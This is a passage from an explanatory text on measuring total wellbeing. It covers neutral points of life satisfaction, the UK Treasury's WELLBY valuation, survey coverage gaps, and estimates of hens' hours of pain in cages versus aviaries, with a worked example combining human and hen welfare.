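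The estimated average effect can be wrong even when nobody's scale changes. Benjamin and colleagues point out that people with larger stretchers, whose scores move more for the same change in wellbeing, count for more in the average. Suppose a treatment raises Maya's wellbeing by 1 unit on the common scale and lowers Tom's by 1.2. If her stretcher is 1.5 and his is 0.5, her score rises by 1.5 and his falls by 0.6. The average score rises by 0.45, although average wellbeing has fallen by 0.1.

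Goff shows that the direction of an effect can be identified under weaker conditions. If people never give a lower answer when they feel better, their scales don't depend on the treatment, and the treatment affects everyone in the same direction, average scores will move in that direction. Comparing the sizes of two effects is harder, especially when one treatment is all-or-nothing, such as getting a job, and the other comes in amounts, such as income. When people's scales are roughly linear and have many points, the comparison can overstate the effect of the all-or-nothing treatment by a factor of up to two. In Goff's simulations, the error was serious only when the effects were implausibly large.

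Random assignment also balances people only within each trial. Suppose one trial tests therapy in Ghana and another tests cash transfers in Kenya, and both treatments improve wellbeing by 1 point on the common scale. If the average stretcher is 1.3 in Ghana and 0.8 in Kenya, the reported gains will be 1.3 and 0.8 points, and therapy will seem to do over 60% more good. Funders who use WELLBYs to choose between charities often make comparisons like this.

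At the workshop, Kaiser said that researchers "know nothing about" whether interventions such as cash, therapy or bed nets change how people use the scale. He suggested adding vignettes, calibration questions and questions about past life satisfaction to randomised trials. Miles Kimball, who worked on the calibration study, proposed also asking participants to report something measurable, such as their height, both in physical units and on a rating scale. If the treatment group rates its height higher than the control group does, but is no taller and gives the same answers to the calibration questions, its members are probably trying to please the researchers.

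## The zero point and population totals

Comparing two countries' averages doesn't require a neutral point, because moving the zero changes both averages equally. With totals, moving the zero up by one point lowers every person's score by one point, so the total falls more in the country with more people.

Suppose one country has 10 million people with an average wellbeing score of 7, and another has 20 million with an average of 5. A country's total wellbeing is *N*(*m* − *z*), where *N* is the number of people, *m* is their average score and *z* is the neutral point.

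| Neutral point | 10 million people averaging 7 | 20 million people averaging 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 million points | 100 million points |
| 3 | 40 million | 40 million |
| 4 | 30 million | 20 million |

The two populations have equal total welfare when the neutral point is (100 − 70) / (20 − 10) = 3. The larger population has more welfare if the neutral point is below 3 and less if it is above 3, even though everyone's answers are the same in each row.

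What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes the classical utilitarian approach as adding up all citizens' life satisfaction scores. Adding up the raw scores treats 0 as neutral, so even a person who answers 1 raises the total.

The choice of neutral point can determine whether a country's total is positive or negative. India has about 1.45 billion people and an average ladder score of 4.536. With the neutral point at 2, its total is about 3.7 billion points, more than a hundred times Finland's. With the neutral point at 5, its total is about −670 million, below the zero it would have if nobody lived there.

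### Three candidates that can come apart

People who talk about a neutral level of wellbeing may mean any of three things:

1. *No net feeling.* The pleasure and suffering in someone's experience exactly balance.
2. *A life no better than non-existence.* If someone stayed at this level permanently, going on living would be neither good nor bad for them, leaving aside any effect on other people.
3. *The midpoint of the scale.* On a scale from 0 to 10, this is 5.

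For a hedonist, the first two coincide. Life is worth continuing if it will contain more pleasure than suffering, and Samuelsson and colleagues point out that on this theory a person's own opinion makes no difference. (Knutsson would ask whether there is any fact about when pleasure and suffering balance.) On other theories of welfare, the two can differ. Someone might reasonably want to live through years of net suffering to finish a book or see a grandchild grow up.

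The meaning of the midpoint depends on the scale's labels. Samuelsson and colleagues used a scale from "extremely dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied", so 5 is the obvious answer for someone who is neither. But the UK's official question runs from "not at all" satisfied to "completely" satisfied, which makes 5 sound more like half satisfied. The official question about happiness yesterday has the same labels, and a person who was "not at all" happy could have been miserable or felt nothing much.

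A person's life satisfaction can also differ from how they feel. Suppose Rosa wanted to be a musician, works in a shop and rates her life 3, but enjoys most of her days. Her neighbour has achieved everything he wanted and rates his life 8, but is in pain from morning to night. Treating the midpoint of the scale as zero feeling would misclassify both of them, and no other single score would be right for both. Researchers could at most find the score at which people's feelings balance on average.

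Ratings of feelings have a more natural zero, where positive and negative feelings cancel out, but its position depends on how researchers combine the ratings. Nadia's average for the day fell from +2 to about 0.4 when her strongest negative feeling replaced the average of her negative feelings. A different list of feelings could have put her below zero.

### Arguments for 0, for 5 and for something in between

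Researchers have used both 0 and 5 as the neutral point for life satisfaction. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, describe a problem with each. If the neutral point is 0, no life can be bad for the person living it, not even one of constant agony, because nobody can score below 0. If it is 5, many people have lives that are bad for them, and keeping them alive makes things worse. Any number in between avoids both conclusions, but Dupret and Plant think it would be arbitrary without a theory to support it.

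The objection to setting the zero point at 5 is weaker for a hedonist than it first seems, because how many people suffer more than they enjoy is a question of fact, and an unwelcome answer could still be true. A better objection is that many people who answer 3 or 4 may, like Rosa, have mostly pleasant days, in which case 5 is too high.

Dupret and Plant suggest that different measures may need different neutral points. A hedonist might put it at 5 on a happiness scale where 5 means neither happy nor unhappy, but much lower on a life satisfaction scale. When people put the neutral point for life satisfaction at around 2, they may be guessing that a person at 2 would have about as much happiness as unhappiness. Researchers could test this with experience sampling of people who rate their lives 1, 2 or 3.

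The forum post *Global life satisfaction distribution* shows how much the share of people with lives below neutral depends on where the neutral point is set. It estimates that the share was about 6.4% in 2020 if the neutral point was 0.949. But it puts the world's average life satisfaction at 5.14, so with a neutral point of 5 the share would probably be close to half. The figure of 0.949 is a geometric mean of estimates from Africa and the UK. The calculation was supposed to find the scale's true zero, but a geometric mean makes sense only if the estimates are already measured from a true zero.

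Health economists face a similar problem. They usually give full health a value of 1 and being dead a value of 0, which lets them give negative values to states worse than death. *Drop Dead* (2020), from the Office of Health Economics, notes that there is no agreement on how low these values can go and questions whether being dead has to be the zero point.

### Asking people where the neutral point is

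In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot survey, Samuelsson and colleagues asked 128 British adults, recruited through the study recruitment website Prolific, about two of the three candidates separately. All respondents were asked to imagine being "just as satisfied as you were dissatisfied with your life overall" and place themselves on the scale. The average answer was 5.30, and 69.5% chose exactly 5.

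A group of 79 also said how low their life satisfaction would have to fall before their life stopped being worth living for them, leaving aside effects on others. Their average answer was 1.26. Almost half (48.1%) chose 0 and another 21.5% chose 1. The other 49 answered yes or no to whether a life at one randomly chosen level from 0 to 5 would be worth living, but they were too few for detailed results.

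The gap of four points between the two averages is far too large to be sampling error, which is only about half a point either way for the lower figure. Most of these people thought that a life they were dissatisfied with could still be well worth living. Samuelsson and colleagues offer several explanations:

- People may care about happiness more than satisfaction, and expect to be fairly happy even if they were dissatisfied.
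- They may have imagined a bad patch instead of a whole life at that level.
- They may have thought about their families despite the instruction not to.
- They may have felt that it was wrong to call any but the most miserable life not worth living.

The first explanation would make the answers useful to hedonists, but the others would make 1.26 too low. It could also be too high, because some of those who chose 0 may have meant that life would be worth living at any level of satisfaction, and the scale had no lower number. The questions were also difficult. In an even earlier trial with 24 people, many gave such implausibly high answers that the researchers simplified the survey and started again.

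Dupret and Plant have collected the other attempts, several of them unpublished. Some used a scale from 0 to 100, which the table converts to 0 to 10.

| Question | Sample | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where on the ladder is life worse than dying? | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When does life stop being worth living? (the pilot) | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| How much length of life would you trade for quality? | 75, UK | 2.00 |
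| Which policies that save people from dying are better? | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| At what level would you rather be alive than dead? | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Which policies that save people from non-existence are better? | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| When are you as satisfied as dissatisfied? (the pilot) | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| What is the least you would accept for an extra year of life? | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

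The average of all eight is 2.82, but it combines answers to different questions. Without the last two rows, where people weren't asked to compare life with death or non-existence, the average falls to 1.87. Weighting by sample size gives 2.58, but the one survey in Brazil, China and the UK has 88% of the weight.

Hedonists might be most interested in the survey of 35 people, because its scale ran from the worst pain, suffering and unhappiness to the best pleasure, positive experience and happiness. The answer of 2.49 suggests that people would accept a life well below the middle of that scale. They may think the worst suffering is much further from neutral than the best pleasure is, which would put neutral above the midpoint. Or they may want to live for reasons other than pleasure. The sample was small and there were no follow-up questions, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

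Researchers need only the average neutral point, not each person's, to calculate a population's total, because adding up (*sᵢ* − *zᵢ*) for everyone gives *N* times the difference between the average score and the average neutral point. If Maya's neutral point is 1 and Tom's is 4, researchers only need to know that the average is 2.5. But they would need each person's own neutral point to count how many lives are below it.

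### The Treasury's price for a WELLBY

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so raising ten people's life satisfaction by half a point for two years produces 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 10 WELLBYs. This calculation assumes that every step on the scale represents the same amount of wellbeing and that everyone uses the scale in the same way. It does not require a neutral point, because these people would have been alive anyway.

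In the UK, officials can convert WELLBYs into money and compare them with a policy's cost. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a policy raises a person's life satisfaction by 0.2 points, the benefit is worth £2,600 for each year it lasts.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The higher one is based on how much life satisfaction rises with income. HM Treasury divided average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96, its figure for the rise in life satisfaction points per unit of log income, to get £15,649. The result depends heavily on that 1.96. In Deaton's American data, a unit of log income was associated with a rise of only 0.41 steps on the ladder, which would give about £75,000. The two figures come from different questions, countries and methods, so comparing them gives only a rough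 indication of the uncertainty.

The lower estimate starts from the government's value for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, which is £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems have an average life satisfaction of about 8, and HM Treasury assumed that a life at 1 is no better than death. A healthy year is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs, so one WELLBY is worth £70,158 / 7, or about £10,000.

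The neutral point therefore affects the price even when a policy only makes lives better. Here is what the same calculation gives for other neutral points:

| Neutral point | WELLBYs in a healthy year | Value of one WELLBY |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | £8,770 |
| 1 | 7 | £10,023 |
| 2 | 6 | £11,693 |
| 5 | 3 | £23,386 |

The reasons for choosing 1 are weak. HM Treasury cites the British survey that found a neutral point of about 2, but thinks this may be too high because fewer people take their own lives than answer 2 or lower. Suicide rates are poor evidence of when life stops being good for someone, since people in despair may stay alive because they hope to recover or want to spare their families.

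The final price doesn't match the assumption either. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a healthy year worth £70,158 equals 5.4 WELLBYs. For someone with a life satisfaction of 8, that implies a neutral point of about 2.6.

HM Treasury tells officials to update the price by multiplying it by the rise in prices and by the rise in GDP per person to the power of 1.3, because an extra pound is worth less to richer people. *The C-WELLBY* (2025), a paper on extending the measure to children, gives the updated value as £15,920 in 2024 prices.

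The method hasn't changed since 2021. *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2026), the Treasury's main manual for judging spending proposals, keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the existing guidance for its value. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether there would be new guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, mentioned both documents but announced no update (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

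For policies that extend lives, the manual has separate prices for a year of life and for a QALY. Officials can therefore value a longer life without choosing a neutral point themselves, but anyone who compares the two kinds of price still relies on a neutral point.

### Better lives or longer ones

When researchers use WELLBYs to count the benefits of both improving and extending lives, they have to choose the neutral point openly. Samuelsson and colleagues compare two programmes for 100 people whose life satisfaction is 6. The first raises it to 8 for one year, and the second gives each person an extra year of life at 6.

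| Programme | Neutral point at 0 | Neutral point at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve lives from 6 to 8 | 100 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs | 100 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs |
| Extend lives by a year at 6 | 100 × 6 = 600 WELLBYs | 100 × 1 = 100 WELLBYs |

Extending lives does three times as much good as the other programme if the neutral point is 0, the same amount if it is 4, and half as much if it is 5. For longer extensions, Dupret and Plant add up each year's wellbeing above the neutral point, discount later years slightly because the future is uncertain, and add the benefit of the grief that the person's family and friends avoid.

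A higher neutral point also makes extending a satisfied person's life look more valuable relative to extending a dissatisfied person's. If the neutral point is 0, a year at Finland's average of 7.764 is worth 2.4 times as much as a year at Sierra Leone's average of 3.251. If it is 2, the year in Finland is worth 4.6 times as much, and if it is 5, the extra year in Sierra Leone counts as a harm. Few people would want a health service to follow this reasoning, and differences in how people use the scale could also make the comparison wrong.

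Donors to charities that work in poor countries face the same choice. *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022) compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression. The result depended on the neutral point and on whether and why death is bad. According to deprivationism, death is bad because it takes away the good life someone would have had, so saving the youngest matters most. Another view gives less weight to infants than to older children, and Epicureans think death isn't bad for the person who dies.

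Bednets did more good per dollar than therapy only under deprivationism with a neutral point below 1. Across all the combinations, they ranged from 1.3 times as good as therapy to one-twelfth as good. These ratios are out of date because the Happier Lives Institute has since revised many of its estimates of what the charities achieve, but better data on bednets and therapy would not settle where the neutral point is. A hedonic total is closest to deprivationism because it counts the loss of all the feelings that a child who dies would have had.

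### When the population grows

Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of welfare, while average utilitarians want the greatest welfare per person. They can disagree about whether a country is making progress even when they accept the same survey results.

Suppose a country grows from 10 million to 11 million people while its average score falls from 6 to 5.8. An average utilitarian concludes that things have got worse. A total utilitarian's conclusion depends on the neutral point. If the neutral point is 2, the total rises from 40 million points to 41.8 million. If it is 5, the total falls from 10 million to 8.8 million. If it is 3.8, the total stays the same.

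Both views have implications that many people reject. On the average view, the world would be better if people whose lives were good but below average disappeared. On the total view, an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, thriving one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

The economists Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, worked out how much the choice matters for 101 countries between 1960 and 2019. They used consumption instead of survey scores, and calculated growth in total welfare as

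*v* × population growth + growth in consumption per person

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States in 2006 it was $185,000 / $38,000, or about 4.9, so 1% more people counted for as much as 4.9% more consumption each.

Consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1% a year across these countries, but total welfare grew by 6.2%. In Japan, consumption per person rose sixfold and the population by 30%. In Mexico, both roughly tripled. Japan did much better per person, but Mexico did better in total and moved from the 36th percentile of countries to the 88th.

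These results also depend on a neutral point, which nobody asked people about. Adhami and colleagues gave death a value of zero and assumed that the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption. On their figures, life is worth nothing to someone who consumes about $290 a year. If a year of life were worth half as much to Americans, that level would rise to about $3,300. Ethiopia's *v* for 2019, which was just under 2, would then be negative, and population growth there would count as a loss.

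## Populations that cannot answer a survey

A national happiness average describes the people whom interviewers can select and question. Hedonic utilitarians count everyone who feels, including babies, prisoners and hens.

### People outside the sampling frame

Gallup's *World Poll Methodology* says that the poll covers more than 150 countries, which are home to 98% of the world's adults. Some of those adults can't be sampled, because the target population is civilians aged 15 or over who don't live in institutions. This excludes soldiers, prisoners, and residents of care homes and long-stay hospitals, as well as children under 15.

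Interviewers also stay away from some dangerous areas. Gallup's *World Poll Dataset Details* (2025) records that interviewers for the 2006 survey in Burundi avoided places that had poor security or were occupied by rebels, where about 10% of the population lived.

The UK's Annual Population Survey has similar gaps because it samples private households and puts its wellbeing questions only to people aged 16 or over, who have to answer for themselves. Surveys that sample households miss people who sleep on the street, though surveys that sample mobile phone numbers may reach a few.

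Leaving out a small group hardly changes an average. If 1% of adults live in institutions and would score 3 points lower than everyone else, the published average is too high by only 0.03. But if a government made its prisons or care homes much less miserable, its score would not directly improve.

Children are a much larger group. In some African countries, more than 40% of people are under 15. Multiplying an adult average by the whole population, as in the earlier calculation for India, gives every child the average adult's score. About a quarter of Indians are under 15, so if their average score were actually one point higher than that of adults, India's total would be about 360 million points higher.

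### What children can report

The OECD's *Why and how to measure children's subjective well-being* (2026) reviews which questions children can answer at different ages.

| Age | Suitable questions |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | Feelings at or around the time of the survey; children struggle to judge their lives as a whole |
| About 10 to 12 | Recent positive and negative feelings; life satisfaction, preferably through several simple questions |
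| 12 and over | Whether the things they do are worthwhile |
| 15 and over | The standard adult life satisfaction question |

Young children can report feelings before they can evaluate their lives, which helps hedonic measurement, but international surveys don't take full advantage of this. PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-old pupils in more than 80 countries, has an optional questionnaire with questions about feelings "yesterday". Fewer than a third of the participating countries used it in 2018 and 2022. Another survey, Children's Worlds, asks 10- and 12-year-olds how often they felt happy, calm, full of energy, sad, stressed or bored in the past two weeks.

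It is also hard to track wellbeing from childhood into adulthood. Surveys of younger children use sets of questions that surveys of older teenagers don't, so a difference between the age groups may come from the questions. Even for 15-year-olds, PISA and a large health survey give different results. The OECD attributes this partly to sampling, timing and setting, such as whether pupils have just taken a test. It recommends measuring wellbeing from around age 10, because wellbeing tends to fall as children become adolescents.

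Many of these surveys also struggle to reach children with disabilities and those outside mainstream schools. The four international surveys that the OECD describes include no children under 8.

### Evidence without words

Babies and people with advanced dementia cannot answer a survey question by choosing a number from 0 to 10, so nurses judge their pain from their faces, cries and movements. Animal scientists use similar evidence, but the populations they study are far larger. Animal Ethics' *Utilitarianism* estimates that people kill more than 80 billion mammals and birds, a trillion fish and a thousand trillion invertebrates for food every year. Wild animals may number 10¹⁸ or more.

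Researchers can let animals choose. If a hen pushes open a door weighted with two kilograms to reach a nest, but gives up at one kilogram when a perch is behind it, she probably wants the nest more. Choice tests give some idea of how strongly an animal wants one thing compared with another, but they don't show whether the chosen option feels good or only less bad. Wanting can also differ from experienced utility in animals, as it does in people.

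Choices can give more direct evidence of pain when one option is a painkiller. Danbury and colleagues (2000) offered chickens ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate proportionately more of the drugged feed than healthy ones, and the lamer they were, the more of it they chose. This suggests that lameness hurts and that severe lameness hurts more, though the experiment doesn't show how much more.

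Tests of optimistic or pessimistic judgement are designed to detect mood. Harding, Paul and Mendl (2004) trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and not to press it when they heard another, to avoid an unpleasant noise. They then played tones in between. Rats whose housing kept changing unpredictably were slower to respond to the in-between tones close to the food tone, as though they were less inclined to expect food. The test can show that one group is in a worse mood than another, but not whether either group feels bad overall. Nobody knows how large a difference in feeling a given delay represents.

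Ordinary behaviour can show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, especially when animals learn from what happened. *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* reports that most species of fish struggle when taken out of water and later avoid places where this has happened to them. A reflex could explain the struggling but is a poor explanation for the avoidance. Behaviour is a less reliable guide to how intense a feeling is, because prey animals often hide their pain.

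Physiological measures can show how strongly an animal's body is responding, but they may not distinguish pleasure from distress. Stress hormones, for example, rise during mating as well as during fear.

Scientists usually combine several kinds of evidence. *Moving hens into cages affects cognitive performance, extinction learning and motivation* reports an experiment on 60 hens from a commercial aviary (a cage-free shed with perches, nests and litter). Moving them into cages changed how they learned and how strongly rewards motivated them. A hen that works less hard for a treat may have lost some of her capacity for enjoyment, as many depressed people do, but she may also be frightened or unfit.

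Farm inspectors need quicker measures. *Optimising the selection of welfare indicators in farm animals* found that plumage damage, injurious pecking and records of deaths from pecking could together identify as many welfare problems in hens as a set of six indicators. These measures help inspectors find bad farms, but they don't measure how long or how badly the hens suffer.

### Estimating hours of pain

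The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research organisation, tries to answer both questions for whole populations. It uses "pain" for any unpleasant feeling, including fear and frustration, and sorts it into four intensities:

- *Annoying* pain doesn't disrupt an animal's routine, and the animal can ignore it most of the time.
- *Hurtful* pain is hard to ignore. The animal still eats and explores, but does less of what it is motivated to do and doesn't play.
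- *Disabling* pain is continuously distressing and prevents all enjoyment.
- *Excruciating* pain is normally intolerable even for a few seconds, like the pain of severe burns.

The calculation works as follows:

1. Choose a population, such as hens in conventional cages, and list the harms they face.
2. Divide each harm into stages. A fracture, for example, might have an initial injury, a period of inflammation and a period of healing.
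3. Use published research to estimate how long each stage lasts and what share of it belongs in each category of pain.
4. Multiply the durations by the shares and add up the stages, which gives the hours of pain for an affected animal.
5. Multiply by the share of animals affected, then add up all the harms.

If *p*ⱼ is the share of animals that suffer harm *j*, *d*ⱼₛ the length of its stage *s*, and *q*ⱼₛₖ the share of that stage spent at intensity *k*, the average animal's hours at intensity *k* are

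*H*ₖ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ Σₛ *d*ⱼₛ*q*ⱼₛₖ

*Pain-Track* uses a broken leg as an example. If the first stage lasts 60 minutes and the estimated shares are 10% excruciating, 70% disabling and 20% hurtful, that stage adds 6 minutes to the excruciating total, 42 to the disabling total and 12 to the hurtful total.

One of the most important injuries in hens is a fracture of the keel bone, the ridge along the breast. The institute estimates that this fracture causes an affected hen about 2,248 hours of hurtful pain. About 40% of hens in conventional cages are affected, so the average per caged hen is 0.4 × 2,248, or about 899 hours. The researchers give ranges for the durations and the share of hens affected, and a computer draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the result.

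### Hens in cages and aviaries

A hen in a conventional cage has less space than an A4 sheet of paper. The forum post *Welfare Footprint Project* gives the hours of annoying, hurtful and disabling pain that a hen avoids by living in an aviary instead. These totals add up the Welfare Footprint Institute's 2021 estimates for each harm. The estimates cover fractures, pecking injuries, a common infection called peritonitis, frustrated behaviour such as nesting and foraging, and removal from the farm for slaughter.

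| Intensity | Conventional cage (hours) | Aviary (hours) | Reduction (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 6,667 | 2,022 | 4,645 |
| Hurtful | 4,053 | 1,740 | 2,313 |
| Disabling | 431 | 156 | 275 |
| Excruciating | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

These are averages over a laying phase of 40 to 60 weeks. At about 320 eggs per hen, that is roughly 80 minutes of disabling pain per egg in conventional cages and 30 minutes in aviaries. Furnished cages, which have a nest, perches and a little more space, fall in between. A hen in an aviary spends 1,410 fewer hours in hurtful pain and 4,065 fewer hours in annoying pain than a hen in a furnished cage.

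The Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, a book by more than 60 scientists, was still forthcoming in December 2026. It will give more complete figures, covering 140 kinds of experience from hatchery to slaughter, including those of breeding birds and male chicks.

### What the hen figures depend on

Frustrated nesting accounts for 324 of the 431 hours of disabling pain in conventional cages, so most of the 275 hours that an aviary saves must come from giving hens somewhere to nest. The nesting estimate amounts to an hour and a half of distress a day over 50 weeks, much of it so severe that it prevents all enjoyment. Hens seem strongly motivated to find a nest before laying, but that doesn't establish that being unable to find one hurts as much as the worst days of a fracture. If frustrated nesting is only hurtful, not disabling, aviaries have a much smaller advantage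 in disabling pain, or none.

The estimates also count each source of pain separately, so an hour in which a hen has a broken bone and can't forage counts as two hours of pain. This is why the four figures for conventional cages add up to about 11,150 hours, although 50 weeks contain only 8,400. Our World in Data's *Levels of pain endured by the average hen in different production systems* converts the hours into days of 16 waking hours, which gives a caged hen about 417 days of annoying pain in a laying phase of about 350 days.

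The institute's own researchers have since argued that overlapping pains probably don't simply add together, because severe pain takes up so much attention that little is left for another pain. Counting them separately may therefore overstate the totals for both systems, probably by more for cages, where more problems overlap.

The estimates also depend on which harms are counted. The *Cage Free White Paper* (2025) from PETA, an animal rights group, describes hens in cage-free sheds piling up as they compete for nest boxes, and some of them suffocating. The institute's list of harms doesn't include smothering. On the other hand, the estimates leave out pleasure. *Multi-tissue transcriptomic profiling reveals the internal physiological landscape of laying hens* found that comfort behaviours, which scientists treat as a sign of good welfare, were more common in cage-free hens than in caged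 ones. The pain figures alone can't show whether a hen's life in either system is above the neutral point.

Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* tested how much the estimates depend on who makes them. William McAuliffe recruited three poultry welfare scientists to redo four of the institute's estimates from the same published research, without seeing the originals. They agreed fairly well on the severity of sudden injuries such as fractures and electrocution, but less well on peritonitis and heat stress, which last longer.

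The scientists were too confident about durations and about how many animals each harm affected, since their ranges usually overlapped by less than half. The institute's estimates were mostly lower than theirs, which counts against the suspicion that it exaggerates how much chickens suffer. This comparison doesn't rule out a bias between housing systems, because nobody estimated the same harm in both cages and aviaries. The institute now combines estimates from several people.

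### Combining the four intensities

The categories only rank pain by intensity, so anyone calculating a hedonic total has to decide how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as an hour of disabling pain. In *We Measure the Evidence. You Make the Call. Here's Why*, the Welfare Footprint Institute leaves it to others to draw conclusions from its estimates.

Suppose an hour of annoying pain counts as 0.1 points of suffering, hurtful pain as 1, disabling pain as 10 and excruciating pain as 100. A hen in a conventional cage then has about 9,035 points and a hen in an aviary about 3,506, a reduction of 61%. If excruciating pain counts as 100,000 points an hour, the reduction is 47%. As that weight rises further, the reduction approaches 20%, which is the reduction in excruciating pain alone. That amounts to only 36 seconds per hen, which is too small to distinguish from error in the estimates.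 So aviaries do better across a wide range of weights, but not clearly if excruciating pain is almost all that counts.

The reduction in the total can also differ from the reduction per hen. *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production* (2026) points out that restricting cages could require more hens to produce the same number of eggs. With the first set of weights, the flock would have to grow to about 2.6 times its size to cancel the benefit, much more than a lower egg yield could plausibly require.

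### Comparing a hen's pain with a person's

The institute defines its categories by how much a pain disrupts an animal's life, so a hen and a person can both be in disabling pain while one feels much more than the other. A thousandfold difference in sensitivity is implausible between two people, but not between a person and a shrimp.

*Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, part of a series on comparing the welfare of species, values experiences by duration and intensity, as the hedonic total does. To compare species, researchers therefore need to know each one's welfare range, which is how far its feelings extend from the worst to the best. They can then multiply that range by the probability that the species feels anything. If there is a 40% chance that shrimps feel, and a shrimp that feels has a fifth of a human's range, each shrimp gets an expected weight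 of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

One simple proposal is to estimate the range from the number of neurons in the brain:

weight = (animal's neurons / human neurons)ᵃ

Chickens have about 220 million neurons and humans about 86 billion. If *a* is 1, so that the weight is proportional to the number of neurons, a chicken's weight is about 0.0026. If *a* is 0.5, it is about 0.05, and if *a* is 0, it is 1. No experiment has established the right value of *a*, or that neurons are the right thing to count. Much of a human brain deals with language and planning, and it isn't clear why these should make a broken bone hurt more.

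Intelligence could increase or reduce suffering. A person can dread an operation for weeks, which a hen presumably can't, but a person also knows that the pain will end. A hen may have nothing to distract her from it. *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* concludes in its summary that there are currently no good measures of intensity across species. It mentions some evidence that a type of fast brain rhythm tracks the intensity of pain in humans and other mammals. Even if that holds up, researchers would still have to show that the same rhythm means the same amount of pain in different brains.

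Alonso and Schuck-Paim, who developed the Welfare Footprint method, consider it unresolved which species feel and how intensely. They suggest looking at the evolutionary benefits and drawbacks. Pain helps an animal in danger by making it drop everything else, and a hen with a broken bone needs an urgent signal as much as a person does. But the capacity for intense feeling may require energy, so it should evolve only where the benefit justifies the energy used.

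Even so, an animal might need to distinguish many degrees of danger without needing its worst pain to be very intense. Counting the noticeable steps in its pain, as Edgeworth's unit does for pleasure, would then overstate its suffering.

Expected weights also allow very uncertain guesses about very numerous animals to dominate the total. At a weight of one in ten thousand, a thousand trillion invertebrates would count as much as 100 billion people for each hour they were alive. Some people take this as a reason to care about invertebrates, others as a reason to distrust the method. The arithmetic can't settle who is right, but a hedonic utilitarian would need a reason to think invertebrates feel nothing to avoid the problem by giving them a weight of zero.

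### Happier people and a lower total

Suppose a country becomes richer, its people become slightly happier, and they start eating twice as many eggs. The assumptions are:

- There are 10 million people, awake for 16 hours a day. Their average feeling rises from +2 to +2.1 points per waking hour.
- The number of hens in conventional cages rises from 10 million to 20 million, and each hen's laying phase counts as one year.
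- An hour of annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating pain counts as −0.1, −1, −10 and −100 points. A person's hour at +1 exactly offsets a person's hour of hurtful pain.
- Overlapping pains add together, and the hens feel no pleasure.
- A hen's pain counts for a tenth as much as human pain in the same category, because she feels a tenth as much.
- Nothing else changes, and no other animals are affected.

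Each person gains 0.1 × 16 × 365 = 584 points a year, or 5.84 billion for the whole population. Each additional hen loses about 9,035 × 0.1, or 903 points, which comes to 9.03 billion for 10 million hens.

| | Before (billion points) | After (billion points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | +116.8 | +122.6 |
| Hens | −9.0 | −18.1 |
| Total | +107.8 | +104.6 |

Average human happiness has risen, but the combined total for humans and hens has fallen by about 3.2 billion points. If the additional hens lived in aviaries instead of cages, they would lose only 3.5 billion points and the total would rise by 2.3 billion. The total would also rise, by 1.3 billion, if the hens lived in cages but overlapping pains made their suffering half the sum of the individual pains.

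The weight given to each species matters most. The total falls if a hen's pain counts more than about 0.065 times as much as a person's, and rises if it counts less. Weighting by number of neurons puts a hen far below that threshold, while equal weighting puts it far above. The average for people rises by the same 0.1 points whatever weight is used.
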